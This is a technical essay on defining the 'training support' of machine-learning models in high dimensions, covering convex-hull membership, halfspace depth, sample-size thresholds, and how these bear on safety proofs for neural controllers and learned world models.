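# What Counts as Inside the Training Support in High-Dimensional Input Spaces

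## What "inside the training support" is supposed to mean

A machine-learning model is a function whose numbers are adjusted during training until it roughly reproduces a finite set of examples. These examples, each an input with its known output, are the training set. The training support is, loosely, the part of the space of possible inputs that the training set represents. Engineers and researchers often say that a model is reliable inside its training support and unreliable outside it. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) gives a standard version of this view, in which flexible methods predict well where training data are dense enough, but their flexibility makes them behave arbitrarily where data are missing.

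People who describe an input as "inside the training support" do not agree on where the boundary runs. Without an agreed boundary, the phrase cannot serve as a geometric claim that promises something about every input inside. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, attributes part of the long dispute over whether neural networks can extrapolate to a lack of shared terms. Freeborn's own rough definition refers to the "envelope" of the training data without defining it, and the paper then gives two readings. One is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points with non-negative weights that sum to one. The other is a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface of low dimension inside a space of higher dimension. The choice matters because in high dimensions nearly every new input lies outside the hull, as Balestriero, Pesenti and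 LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, while many of the same inputs plausibly lie on or near the manifold.

### A safety proof with a neural network inside it

The vagueness does little harm in conversation. It does more when someone wants to prove that a system is safe.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a small aircraft that steers itself down a runway using a camera on its wing. The aircraft's state consists of its distance from the centerline and its heading error. A neural network estimates both from an image of 8 by 16 pixels, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle. To prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, a verifier (a program that computes bounds on everything the system could do) needs the set of images the camera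 might deliver from each position. Nobody has a formula for that set. The two state variables are easy to limit, but limiting the images would mean defining every pattern of 128 pixels that looks like a runway.

Their answer was to train another neural network, using 10,000 images from a flight simulator, to generate a plausible image from the two state variables and two extra numbers. The extra numbers represent variation such as whether a dash of the centerline is in view. The verifier can then analyze the whole loop, from state to generated image to steering angle to next state. The resulting proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply if the real camera delivers some other image.

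More recent work by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, shows how weak that link can be. They verified a car that has to brake before it hits an obstacle. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, proved 6,536 of them safe, and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The image generator used for this result came from earlier work and scored only 0.449 for structural similarity to held-out camera frames, where 1 is a perfect match. A generator they built themselves scored 0.713. The result covers every cell, but only for a car that sees through the generator. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their generators match the camera, and the camera frames in their tests were themselves simulated.

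The same structure appears on a much larger scale in guaranteed safe AI, a research framework from 2024. It combines a world model (a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings), a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If part of the world model is a neural network, an error in the network is an error in a premise of the proof. Aviation regulators face a version of this problem too. Stefani et al. (2026) report that European guidance requires anyone seeking to certify a machine-learning component to show that its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work, is complete.

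Many robots carry a safety filter, a monitor that blocks actions it scores as unsafe, and the filter may compute its scores from a learned world model. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that prediction errors in the model can make such a filter overconfident in exactly the regions that are unsafe. One remedy is to restrict the safety proof to inputs on which the neural component can be trusted, and switch to a simpler backup everywhere else. "The training support" is the natural name for that region of trusted inputs.

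### The probabilist's support

Probability theory has an exact definition of support. For a distribution P over inputs,

supp(P) = the intersection of all closed sets C with P(C) = 1.

The support of a distribution P is the smallest closed set that samples from P fall in with probability one. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, explain why the set must be closed. Under a Gaussian distribution on the number line, any single point has probability zero, so the line with that point removed still has probability one. The intersection of all such sets, one for each point, is empty. Restricting the intersection to closed sets avoids this problem. Equivalently, a point x belongs to the support if every ball around x, however small, has positive probability. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) uses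 this form, which is easier to apply.

By that test, the support of a Gaussian in any number of dimensions is the whole space, because its density (probability per unit of volume) is positive everywhere and so every ball has positive probability. An input 40 standard deviations from the mean is in the support, though no one will ever observe such an input. Adding a little Gaussian noise to any distribution also makes its support the whole space, and Gaussian noise is a common model of the noise in a camera sensor. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* notes that some methods for moving a model to new data assume that the support of the new inputs lies within the support of the training inputs. Gaussian noise in the training inputs makes that assumption automatically true, but it implies nothing about accuracy by itself.

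The other obvious candidate is the support of the training set itself. If each of the n training inputs has probability 1/n, the smallest closed set with probability one is just those n points, so a new input is inside only if it exactly repeats an old one. For the taxiing aircraft, the training set contains 10,000 images, while there are about 10^308 possible images if each of the 128 pixels can take 256 shades of gray.

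A true distribution with bounded support would be a middle case between the reading that counts everything as inside and the one that counts nothing new as inside, but samples alone cannot reveal that support. *Learning Robustness with Bounded Failure* (2019) gives an example with four samples on the number line: −1, −0.2, 0.5 and 1. Two distributions can agree exactly on the interval from −1 to 1, and so be equally likely to have produced these samples, yet differ beyond it. To reach the same probability of failure, one requires an interval 1.5 times as wide as the range of the samples and the other requires one six times as wide. Every practical definition of "inside" therefore has to assume a rule for filling in the space between and around the samples.

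### A ring of points

The rival rules are easier to compare on a small example, with twelve training points equally spaced on a circle of radius 1 in the plane. The question is whether the center of the circle is inside the training support.

A point in the plane has two coordinates, so the ambient dimension is 2. The angle alone specifies a point on the ring, so the intrinsic dimension of the data is 1. The gap between the two dimensions is wider for runway images, because each image has 128 pixels but only a few properties of the aircraft and the runway can vary.

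| Rule for filling in | Is the center inside? |
| --- | --- |
| Convex hull | Yes: it is the average of two opposite training points |
| Manifold | No: the surface is the circle, and the center is at distance 1 from it |
| Density level set (all points whose density is at least a chosen value) | No, for any sensible value |
| Neighborhood region (balls of fixed radius around the training points) | No, if the radius is below 1 |
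| Neighborhood region after a feature map | It depends on the feature map |
| Region relative to the functions being learned | It depends on the functions |

For the density answer, suppose that real inputs spread evenly around the ring with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate. The density is then about 0.6 on the ring and about 3 × 10^−21 at the center. The center is still in the probabilist's support because its density is above zero, but any reasonable threshold would exclude it. The neighborhood answer is nearly as clear, because balls of radius 0.27 around the twelve points already cover the whole ring, and the radius can be much larger before they reach the center.

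A feature map is a function, usually the earlier layers of a network, that turns a raw input into a vector of learned features. If the map keeps only a point's horizontal coordinate, the center and the training points at the top and bottom of the ring all go to 0, so the center is at distance zero from those training points. If the map instead keeps only the distance from the origin, all twelve training points go to 1 and the center goes to 0, which leaves it as far from the data as it was in the input space.

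Unlike the other rows of the table, the last starts from the function to be learned. If that function is linear, of the form a + bx + cy, its value at the center is the average of its values at any two opposite points on the ring, so exact data on the ring determine it. If the function can also include squared terms, adding k(1 − x² − y²) to a candidate leaves its values on the ring unchanged but changes its value at the center by k. Since k can be any number, the data don't constrain the value at the center.

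None of these answers is silly.

### What a guarantee needs from the region

Write f for the true function, f̂ for the learned one, S for the region and ε for the largest tolerable error. A support-restricted guarantee is a promise of the form

if x is in S, then ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε.

In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) use a learned model of how a robot moves, which they expect to be accurate only near its training data. They look for a "trusted domain" on which the learned and the true motion differ by at most ε.

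For such a promise to support a safety proof, S needs high coverage, a uniform error bound, a membership test that works at run time, a way to keep the system inside S over time, and independence from how inputs are encoded. We judge the rival definitions by these five requirements.

Coverage is the probability that a new input falls inside S. If coverage is 1 − δ, the error on a new input exceeds ε with probability at most δ, because errors that large can only happen outside S. A system that receives more inputs needs higher coverage. The braking benchmark of Akinwande and colleagues runs for 238 steps. If the input at each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling outside S, the chance that at least one input falls outside can be as high as 238 × 0.001, or about 24%. Coverage also does little to narrow down which region S is. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models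 Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many regions contain 95% of the same distribution.

The error bound has to hold at every point of S. Test scores are usually averages, and an average error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 10 on one input in a thousand. A proof from a verifier of the kind above has to cover every starting state in a cell and every image the generator can produce from it, so a single bad point can break the proof. Enlarging S improves coverage but tends to weaken the error bound. The two readings of the probabilist's support are the extreme cases: the whole space has perfect coverage but usually no useful error bound, while the bare list of training points has an excellent error bound (the training error) but typically no coverage.

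It must also be possible to test whether the current input is in S while the system is running. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) treats a world model's output as relevant to safety only if the system can check that the model applies and can turn the result into constraints that it enforces. The braking controller acts 20 times a second, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds for the check. A region that depends on the true distribution fails this requirement because nobody has the true distribution.

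A system that starts inside S may not stay there. Its own actions determine what it sees next, and a small error at one step can carry it to a place where the errors are larger. Coverage measured on the training distribution does not rule this out. To keep the system inside, Knuth and colleagues shrink the trusted domain by ε on all sides and plan only moves that, according to the learned model, end in the smaller set. The true motion differs from the predicted motion by at most ε, so the robot's actual state remains in the original domain. This argument requires a uniform error bound and a region thick enough to survive the shrinking, which excludes a bare surface such as the ring.

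The last requirement is that an invertible transformation should not move an image into or out of the training support, since the image holds the same information before and after. Le Lan and Dinh state a similar principle for anomaly detection, that given unlimited data and model capacity, no continuous, invertible change of representation should alter which inputs count as anomalous. The probabilist's support meets this requirement. Brown and colleagues show that when a continuous map transforms the data, the new support is the old one passed through the map, together with any limit points. Density does not meet the requirement, because it rises wherever a map squeezes points together and falls wherever a map spreads them out.

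The convex hull has the same problem, which an experiment by Gary Marcus that Freeborn recounts can illustrate. Marcus trained a small network to return its input unchanged, using only even numbers, and the network gave nonsensical results for odd numbers. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so it is inside the hull of the even numbers. In binary, with one coordinate per digit, every even number ends in 0 and 7 ends in 1, so 7 is outside the hull.

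I would be too strict to throw out every definition that fails this test.

Le Lan and Dinh's principle assumes unlimited data. With a finite training set, a good encoding does carry information about which inputs resemble each other. But a guarantee that relies on a definition based on an encoding holds only for that encoding, so it must include the encoding among its assumptions.

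## Why a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull

The convex hull is the easiest of the candidate regions to define because it needs no radius, threshold or feature map. It works well in the plane, where the hull of fifty random points in a disc covers about three quarters of the disc. But in a hundred dimensions, if the data spread out in every direction as a Gaussian does, almost every new point from the same source falls outside the hull of any training set that anyone could collect.

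### One empty halfspace is enough

A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary (a straight line in the plane), including the boundary itself. A point x lies outside the convex hull of a training set exactly when some halfspace contains x and no training point.

If such a halfspace exists, every training point lies strictly on the other side of its boundary, and so does every weighted average of training points. Since x is on the boundary, it is not one of those averages and lies outside the hull. Conversely, suppose x is outside the hull, and let h be the point of the hull nearest to x. The halfspace we need has its boundary through x, perpendicular to the line from x to h, and lies on the side away from h. If it contained a training point p, even on its boundary, the whole segment from h to p would belong to the hull, and points on that segment near h would be closer to x than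 h is. That contradicts the choice of h, so the halfspace contains no training points.

The center of the ring of twelve training points is well inside their convex hull, because every halfspace that contains the center also contains at least six of the points. A new point on the circle, midway between two neighbors, is outside the hull, because all twelve training points lie strictly on one side of the tangent line at that point.

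A point is inside the convex hull only if it passes this test in every direction, and adding dimensions adds directions in which it can fail.

### Halfspace depth

The halfspace depth of x is the smallest probability of any halfspace that contains x. If inputs are spread evenly around the ring, the center has depth 1/2 and every point on the ring has depth 0. *Half-space depth of log-concave probability measures* (Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis, 2022) traces the idea to a 1955 article by Hodges and the word "depth" to the statistician John Tukey, so many authors call it Tukey depth.

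Depth determines, within limits, how many samples it takes to enclose a point. Let N be the smallest sample size at which x has at least an even chance of being inside the hull. Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, prove that

1/2 ≤ depth × N ≤ 3d + 1

for every point of positive depth and every distribution in d dimensions.

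The lower limit follows from the halfspace argument. Take a halfspace that contains x and has probability α, the depth of x. If x is inside the hull, at least one of the n samples must land in that halfspace, and the chance of that is at most nα. So x can have an even chance of being inside only if n is at least 1/(2α). The proof of the upper limit shows that the nth sample multiplies the chance of x being outside by at most n(1 − α)/(n − d). This factor drops below 1 once n exceeds d/α, and by n = 3d/α the chance of x being outside is less than 2^(−d).

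For a standard Gaussian (independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the depth of a point x is Φ(−r), where r is the distance of x from the center and Φ(z) is the probability that a one-dimensional standard Gaussian variable falls below z. This is because the least probable halfspace containing x has x on its boundary and faces directly away from the center, and its probability is Φ(−r). When the dimension d is large, nearly all Gaussian points lie at a distance close to √d from the center, so a typical point has a depth of about Φ(−√d).

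| Dimension d | Depth of a typical point | N is at least about | N is at most about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 × 10^−4 | 640 | 40,000 |
| 30 | 2 × 10^−8 | 2 × 10^7 | 4 × 10^9 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^−24 | 7 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^25 |

From 42 dimensions upward, even ten billion training points are too few to give a typical new point an even chance.

Each coordinate of such a point has an ordinary size of about 1. But the point lies √d standard deviations from the center along its own direction, while the training points, projected onto that direction, form an ordinary bell curve. For the hull to contain a typical point in 100 dimensions, some training point must lie ten standard deviations out in a direction that is independent of the training set.

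Some new points land closer to the center than √d, where the depth is greater, so an estimate based on the typical point understates the chance of falling inside the hull. By the same argument, a random new point falls inside the hull of N samples with probability at most N times the average depth. For the 100-dimensional Gaussian, the average depth is about 5 × 10^−17, so with a million training points the chance is at most about 5 × 10^−11.

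The convex hull of relatively few samples can contain the center of the distribution. Hayakawa and colleagues recount a formula that Wendel proved in 1963 for distributions that are symmetric about their center. In d dimensions, the probability that the hull of n samples contains the center equals the probability of getting at least d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This probability is one half when n = 2d, so 200 samples in 100 dimensions have an even chance of enclosing the center. That rarely helps with new points, because they almost never come from near the center.

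A new point is more likely to fall inside the hull if the training data are deliberately spread out. *Absorption probabilities for Gaussian polytopes, and regular spherical simplices* (Kabluchko and Zaporozhets, 2017) gives an exact formula for the chance that the hull of a Gaussian sample contains a new Gaussian point whose spread is σ times that of the sample. Wendel's formula is the case σ = 0. Suppose the training data in 100 dimensions are ten times as spread out as the new inputs in every coordinate. A typical new point is then only one training standard deviation from the center. Its depth is about 0.16, so by the depth bound, fewer than 2,000 training points give it an even chance of being inside the hull. But nearly all of those training points lie about ten times as far from the center as the new inputs, so being inside this hull is poor evidence that the model was trained on anything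 similar.

### The ball and a misstated theorem

Balestriero and colleagues base their argument on a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball. As they state it, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N others tends to 1 as the dimension d grows if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. They credit the theorem to Bárány and Füredi's *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988), but that paper proves a different result.

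Bárány and Füredi studied the probability that N sample points are all vertices of their convex hull, meaning that none lies inside the hull of the others. They showed that, for any fixed ε > 0, this probability tends to 1 when N = 2^(d/2) d^(−ε) and to 0 when N = 2^(d/2) d^(3/4+ε). So a sample point first falls inside the hull of the others when N is around 2^(d/2). Later in their paper, Balestriero and colleagues correctly define "convex position" to mean that no point is inside the hull of the others, but their main theorem concerns a single new point.

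As a sample grows, one of its points is likely to lie inside the convex hull of the others well before a new point is likely to fall inside the hull. The birthday problem has a similar gap. In a room of 23 people there is an even chance that two share a birthday, but it takes 253 people before a newcomer has an even chance of sharing a birthday with one of them. For points in a high-dimensional ball, the gap is enormously wider.

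A short argument due to Elekes refutes the misstated version. *On Optimal Disc Covers and a New Characterization of the Steiner Center* (2013) gives his result that if each segment from a fixed origin to a sample point is the diameter of a ball, these balls together cover the hull. A point q lies outside the ball for the sample point p exactly when q · p < q · q. If q were outside every ball, averaging this inequality over the sample points with any nonnegative weights that sum to one would show that q is not their weighted average, so q would be outside the hull.

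Place the origin at the center of the unit ball. Each of the smaller balls then has radius at most 1/2, and so at most 2^(−d) of the unit ball's volume. The hull of N points therefore covers at most N/2^d of the unit ball. If the points are drawn uniformly, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull equals the hull's expected share of the volume. At N = 2^(d/2), that chance is at most 2^(−d/2), or about 10^−15 in 100 dimensions, whereas the misstated theorem implies that it is near 1.

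The error matters in moderate dimensions too. By Elekes's argument, at most one in 21,000 new points falls inside the hull of 50,000 training points in 30 dimensions. But 2^(d/2)/d is only about 1,100 there, so someone relying on that figure might conclude that most new points fall inside.

Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, prove the correct threshold. For any fixed x > 0, about

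N = (d/2x)^(d/2)

uniform points have a hull that covers, on average, a fraction of the ball that tends to e^(−x) as d grows. Covering half the ball means x = ln 2, which at d = 100 gives roughly 10^93 points. For comparison, 2^(d/2) is about 10^15, and the misstated threshold, with its extra division by d, is about 10^13.

Even 10^93 is somewhat low, because the theorem describes a limit. Evaluating the exact integral that Bonnet and colleagues start from shows that 10^93 points cover about 43% of the 100-dimensional ball, and that covering half takes about 2 × 10^97. The depth bound is consistent with this. It puts N, the number of points needed to cover half the ball, between about 10^95 and 7 × 10^97, because half of the ball's volume lies within 0.7% of the surface and a point at that distance has a depth of about 4 × 10^−96.

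The correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion that no realistic training set is large enough for new points to fall inside its hull. In the ball, the required number of training points at d = 100 is about 10^80 times their figure. It also grows faster than any fixed base raised to the power d, whereas theirs grows like 1.41^d.

Efron's identity connects the two events. For uniform points in a convex body, the expected number of vertices of the hull of N points equals N times the chance that a new point falls outside the hull of N − 1 others (Giannopoulos and Pafis, 2026, *Wet-part doubling for log-concave probability measures*). By Bárány and Füredi's theorem, it takes about 2^(d/2) points before at least one sample lies inside the hull of the rest. One such sample among 10^15 is very little evidence about whether the next point will fall inside. When there are enough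 samples for their hull to cover half the ball, half of them are still vertices.

Points far from the surface also take many samples to enclose. Pafis (2026), in *Cramér transform, half-space depth and threshold phenomena for convex bodies*, proves that a copy of any convex body, shrunk toward its center by a fixed factor, still contains points that need exponentially many samples. In the 100-dimensional ball, enclosing a point halfway between the center and the surface takes more than 12 million samples.

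### Balls, cubes and other shapes

The ball is an extreme case. For uniform points in a solid cube, Brazitikos and colleagues report that Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid established a threshold of about 2.14^d points, or 10^33 at d = 100. As d grows, the fraction of the cube that the hull covers approaches 0 below this threshold and 1 above it. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) gives the corresponding threshold for a standard Gaussian, about e^(d/2) points.

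The ball requires more sample points than a cube or a Gaussian because its surface is curved. A typical point is within about 0.7/d of the surface, and a flat cut at that distance removes a cap only about √(1.4/d) wide in each direction along the surface. The cap's share of the volume is therefore roughly (1.4/d)^(d/2), ignoring smaller factors, and each added dimension multiplies this share by a smaller number than the last. In a cube or a Gaussian, the coordinates are independent and each contributes a factor of fixed average size, so the share removed by such a cut through a typical point falls only exponentially with d.

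The cube also shows that a hull can fill nearly all of a space's volume and still contain almost no new data. Suppose the training points are random corners of the cube instead of points from its interior. The hull then fills nearly the whole cube with about 1.21^d training points, or about 2 × 10^8 at d = 100. But no corner is an average of other corners, so a new corner is inside the hull only if it repeats a training point. At d = 100, an even chance of that requires about 9 × 10^29 training points. In any data with binary coordinates, such as the binary digits in Marcus's experiment with even and odd numbers, every point is a corner.

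The Gaussian and the uniform distributions on the ball and the solid cube are all log-concave, meaning the logarithm of their density is a concave function. This property rules out well-separated clusters and heavy tails. Brazitikos and colleagues proved that the average depth under any log-concave distribution is at most e^(−cd/L²), where c is a positive constant and L is a number that describes the distribution's shape. It was then unknown whether L could grow with the dimension, a question equivalent to Bourgain's slicing problem. *Affirmative Resolution of Bourgain's Slicing Problem using Guan's Bound* (Klartag and Lehec, 2024) proved that it can't. A new point's chance of falling inside is at most N times the average depth, so to keep that chance from vanishing, the training set has to grow exponentially with d for every log-concave distribution. *Moments of the Cramér transform of log-concave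 probability measures* (Giannopoulos and Tziotziou, 2025) shows that e^(Cd ln d) points are always enough for some constant C, and the uniform distribution on the ball needs that order of growth.

For the same class of distributions, Giannopoulos and Pafis show that the probability of a new point falling outside the hull equals, up to a factor that depends on d, the probability that its depth is below 1/N. The hull is therefore roughly the region of depth at least 1/N, and it grows as samples arrive. A guarantee stated for "the convex hull of the training data" thus covers a different region after every round of data collection.

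Real data often come in clusters, so these theorems do not apply to them directly. The bound on depth × N does, because it assumes nothing about the distribution. But using it requires knowing the depth, which Hayakawa and colleagues describe as difficult to compute even approximately.

### Which dimension counts

These formulas use the dimension of the smallest flat subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart) that contains the data. Balestriero and colleagues write this dimension as d*. It can be far below the ambient dimension and far above the intrinsic dimension.

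They tested the first of these gaps with Gaussian data confined to a flat subspace of dimension 4. Adding ambient coordinates did not change the number of samples needed. The depth bound does not depend on those coordinates either, because any weighted average of points in a flat subspace stays in that subspace. A typical point is at distance 2 from the center and has depth 0.023, so N is between 22 and about 570 whether the ambient space has 5 coordinates or 5 million.

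For the second gap they used a curve (intrinsic dimension 1) that passes through every corner of a simplex, the d-dimensional counterpart of a triangle or tetrahedron. No flat subspace smaller than the full space contains all the corners, so none contains the curve. They conclude that the training set must again grow exponentially with d*, and that a low intrinsic dimension does not help.

The conclusion about intrinsic dimension holds, but how fast the required number of training points grows depends on the shape of the curve. If the walk stays on the straight edges of the simplex, a point on an edge can be an average only of points on that same edge. A new point is therefore inside the hull exactly when training points lie on both sides of it along its edge. With 100 equally likely edges, about 370 training points give a new point an even chance of being inside the hull. This number grows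 in proportion to the number of edges, and therefore linearly with d* rather than exponentially.

If the curve bends so that it lies on the surface of a sphere, as the ring does in two dimensions, no point on it is an average of other points on it. A new point is then outside the hull however many training points there are, unless it repeats one of them. So a set of inputs with intrinsic dimension 1 may need a few hundred samples to enclose new points, or may never enclose them, depending on how the set curves.

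The dependence on d* makes N sensitive to even tiny amounts of noise. Giannopoulos and Pafis note that halfspace depth does not change under an invertible affine map, which is any combination of stretching, rotating, shearing and shifting that can be undone. Depth therefore partly meets the requirement of independence from encoding, but it also ignores scale. Suppose the Gaussian data in the 4-dimensional flat subspace are placed in 100 dimensions, with independent noise of standard deviation one millionth added in each of the other 96 directions. Stretching those directions by a factor of a million turns the data into a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions without changing any point's depth. The noise is far too small to matter for most purposes, yet it raises N from at most 570 to at least 7 × 10^22.

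Allowing a small tolerance removes this effect. Hayakawa and colleagues also define a relaxed depth, which uses only halfspaces that contain the ball of radius ε around x. They prove that if the number of samples is at least 3d divided by the relaxed depth, the hull comes within ε of x with probability above 1 − 2^(−d). In the noisy example with ε = 0.0001, a typical point has a relaxed depth of at least 0.023, so about 13,200 training points are enough.

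For data that spread in 100 directions, tolerance helps much less. With a standard Gaussian and a tolerance of one standard deviation, N for a typical point is still above 4 × 10^18. A typical new point is ten standard deviations from the mean, but a million training points reach only about 4.9 standard deviations in its direction, so it lies about five standard deviations or more from the hull. In the noisy example, a typical new point is less than a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation outside the hull of 13,200 training points, but a yes-or-no test of hull membership classifies both points as outside.

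## What the convex hull says about real data and real errors

Real data have clusters, duplicates and strong correlations that the theorems on random points leave out, so only measurement can show how often a new input falls inside the hull. Whether a model's errors are smaller there must be measured separately. The best argument for using the hull comes from fields that work with only a few variables, where new inputs often fall inside it.

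### A test with a proof either way

Political scientists ask questions such as how a country would have fared under a different form of government. A statistical model will produce an answer to any question like this, even one far from the historical data. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, looked for a way to tell when the answer depends more on the model's assumptions than on the data.

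Statisticians already used the convex hull to define extrapolation, but they rarely computed it for more than a few variables. The hull of n points in k dimensions can have on the order of n^(k/2) flat faces, so 1,000 points in 20 dimensions could have about 10^30. King and Zeng showed that nobody needs to build the hull. To test a point x against training points x₁, …, xₙ, it is enough to look for the weights in the hull's definition:

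λᵢ ≥ 0, Σ λᵢ = 1 and Σ λᵢxᵢ = x.

These conditions are all linear in the weights, so finding the weights is a linear program, which fast solvers can handle. If the solver finds weights, anyone can check them by computing the average. If no such weights exist, some halfspace contains x and no training point, which is just as easy to check. A safety argument can use either proof. The test has no radius or threshold to tune, and it requires neither the model nor the training outputs. In 2006 the test took seconds, even with many variables, but the braking controller would need an answer within 50 milliseconds.

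King and Zeng applied the test to a dataset in which each point is one country in one year. The variables include trade openness, infant mortality, population density and form of government. Canada as an autocracy in 1996 is outside the hull, while Poland as an autocracy in 1990 is inside. The dataset encodes form of government with zeros and ones, and a weighted average of zeros and ones equals 1 only if every term with positive weight is 1. The autocratic Canada is therefore outside because no weighted average of real autocracies matches Canada's other characteristics. King and Zeng then switched every full democracy to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy. Only 28.4% of the 5,814 switched cases were inside the hull.

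Rudolph, Inose and colleagues (2025), in *Everything all at once*, used the hull in the same way for seven classes of pesticide. They wanted to estimate how lower exposure would change the risk of high blood pressure among women in a Californian farming region. A hypothetical 20% cut in two herbicides moved more than 16% of the women's exposures outside the hull of the observed ones. Most were only slightly outside, with 2.7% of all exposures more than 0.05 outside on a scale where each pesticide runs from 0 to 1. A 20% cut in neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide, moved more than 36% outside, and almost half of those were beyond 0.05. Neonicotinoid levels rise and fall with those of most of the other pesticides, so cutting them alone produces mixtures unlike any in the data, even though each level stays within its usual range.

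In simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, a new point in seven dimensions had an even chance of falling inside the convex hull of about 250 Gaussian training points. An ordinary health study could collect that many training points.

Rudolph and colleagues also tried moving each exposure outside the hull to the nearest point in it. After the neonicotinoid cut, 19% of the resulting mixtures contained more glyphosate, one of the two herbicides, than the women's real exposures did. A system that uses this kind of correction to stay inside a hull would have the same problem, because bringing one variable back into range can change others that were fine.

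Both groups warn that a point inside the hull may have no data near it. King and Zeng describe data with a void in the middle, like the center of the ring of twelve training points, so they recommend also reporting what share of the data lies close to the point. By their rule of thumb, about a quarter of the data is close to Hungary as a full democracy in 1989, and almost none is close to Saudi Arabia as a full democracy in 1996.

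They add that, as the sample grows, the hull comes to equal or contain the distribution's support, and they call this conservative. That is true if the aim is to avoid rejecting good questions, but it is dangerous for a safety guarantee, because any extra region consists of inputs that the distribution never produces.

### What membership buys

King and Zeng's main theorem concerns two models with Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, meaning that a change in the input changes their outputs by at most L₁ and L₂ times the size of that change, respectively. If the models agree at some point X* in the middle of the data, they can differ at any other point x by at most (L₁ + L₂)‖x − X*‖. This limit grows with distance from X* and doesn't depend on whether x is inside the hull.

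Membership does help if the function bends slowly. Let M be a limit on the curvature of f, so that its second derivative along any straight line is at most M in size. For a point x = Σ λᵢxᵢ inside the hull, Taylor's theorem gives, for each training point,

f(xᵢ) = f(x) + ∇f(x) · (xᵢ − x) + rᵢ, where |rᵢ| ≤ (M/2)‖xᵢ − x‖².

Now multiply each equation by λᵢ and add them all up. The gradient terms cancel, because the weighted average of the differences xᵢ − x is zero. This leaves

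|Σ λᵢf(xᵢ) − f(x)| ≤ (M/2) Σ λᵢ‖xᵢ − x‖².

The weighted average of the training outputs is therefore exact if f is linear. Otherwise its error can grow with the squared distances from x to the training points used in the average. Many sets of weights usually give the same x. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, so a second linear program can find the set with the smallest bound.

A trained network need not output this average. But suppose the network f̂ fits the training data exactly and has curvature at most M̂. Then f̂ − f is zero at every training point and has curvature at most M + M̂, so the same argument gives

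|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ ((M + M̂)/2) Σ λᵢ‖xᵢ − x‖².

This is the kind of uniform error bound that a support-restricted guarantee needs. It depends on M, which limits a function that nobody knows in full. It also fails for many common networks. Freeborn describes how networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z), consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks. No finite M̂ exists at a kink, and only a bound based on Lipschitz constants is available.

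The ring shows that a point outside the hull can have a smaller error bound than a point inside it. The ring's center is the average of two opposite training points, each at distance 1, so the bound on the error of the weighted average is M/2. The function k(1 − x² − y²), whose curvature is 2k, reaches that bound exactly, since it is zero on the ring and k at the center. A new point on the ring, midway between two training points, is outside the hull. It is still a weighted sum of training points with weights that add up to 1, if some weights can be negative. The derivation works as before, with |λᵢ| in place of λᵢ on the right-hand side, if the curvature limit also holds just outside the hull. A total weight of 1.018 on the two nearest training points and −0.018 on the two farthest gives a bound of about 0.07M, roughly one-seventh of the bound at the center.

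*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves explicit error rates for learning beyond the training domain, and how far beyond the data these bounds extend depends on how regular the function is. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2009) makes a related concession to critics: King and Zeng's data-based tests may be too strict if a researcher really knows the form of the function.

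Researchers often add the square of a variable to a model. In their 2006 article, King and Zeng also advise against including the square in the hull test unless it belongs in the true function. With a single variable x, the points (x, x²) lie on a parabola, and no point on a parabola is an average of other points on it, so adding the square puts every new value of x outside the hull.

### Counting test images

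Balestriero and colleagues measured how often test images fall inside the convex hull of the training images in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small color photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They first tested pixels, either cutting a patch from the center of each image or shrinking the whole image, to get inputs of up to 147 dimensions. With both methods, the share of test images inside the hull fell roughly exponentially as the dimension rose, and it was negligible well before the dimension reached the full number of pixels.

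Networks do not classify raw pixels directly, so Balestriero and colleagues repeated the test on 512 features from ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet. For comparison, they also used 512 random weighted sums of the pixels. In each case they picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 features at random. The training sets had 50,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR, and a million for ImageNet.

| Test images | Features | Inside with 10 features | With 20 | With 30 |
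| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Random sums of pixels | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST | Trained ResNet18 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | Random sums of pixels | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR | Trained ResNet18 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Random sums of pixels | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet | Trained ResNet18 | 90% | 26% | 1% |

These shares cannot rise as more features are added. If an image is a weighted average of training images in all 512 features, the same weights work for any 30 of them. Apart from sampling error, the 1% for ImageNet is therefore an upper bound on the share of images inside the hull when all 512 features are used.

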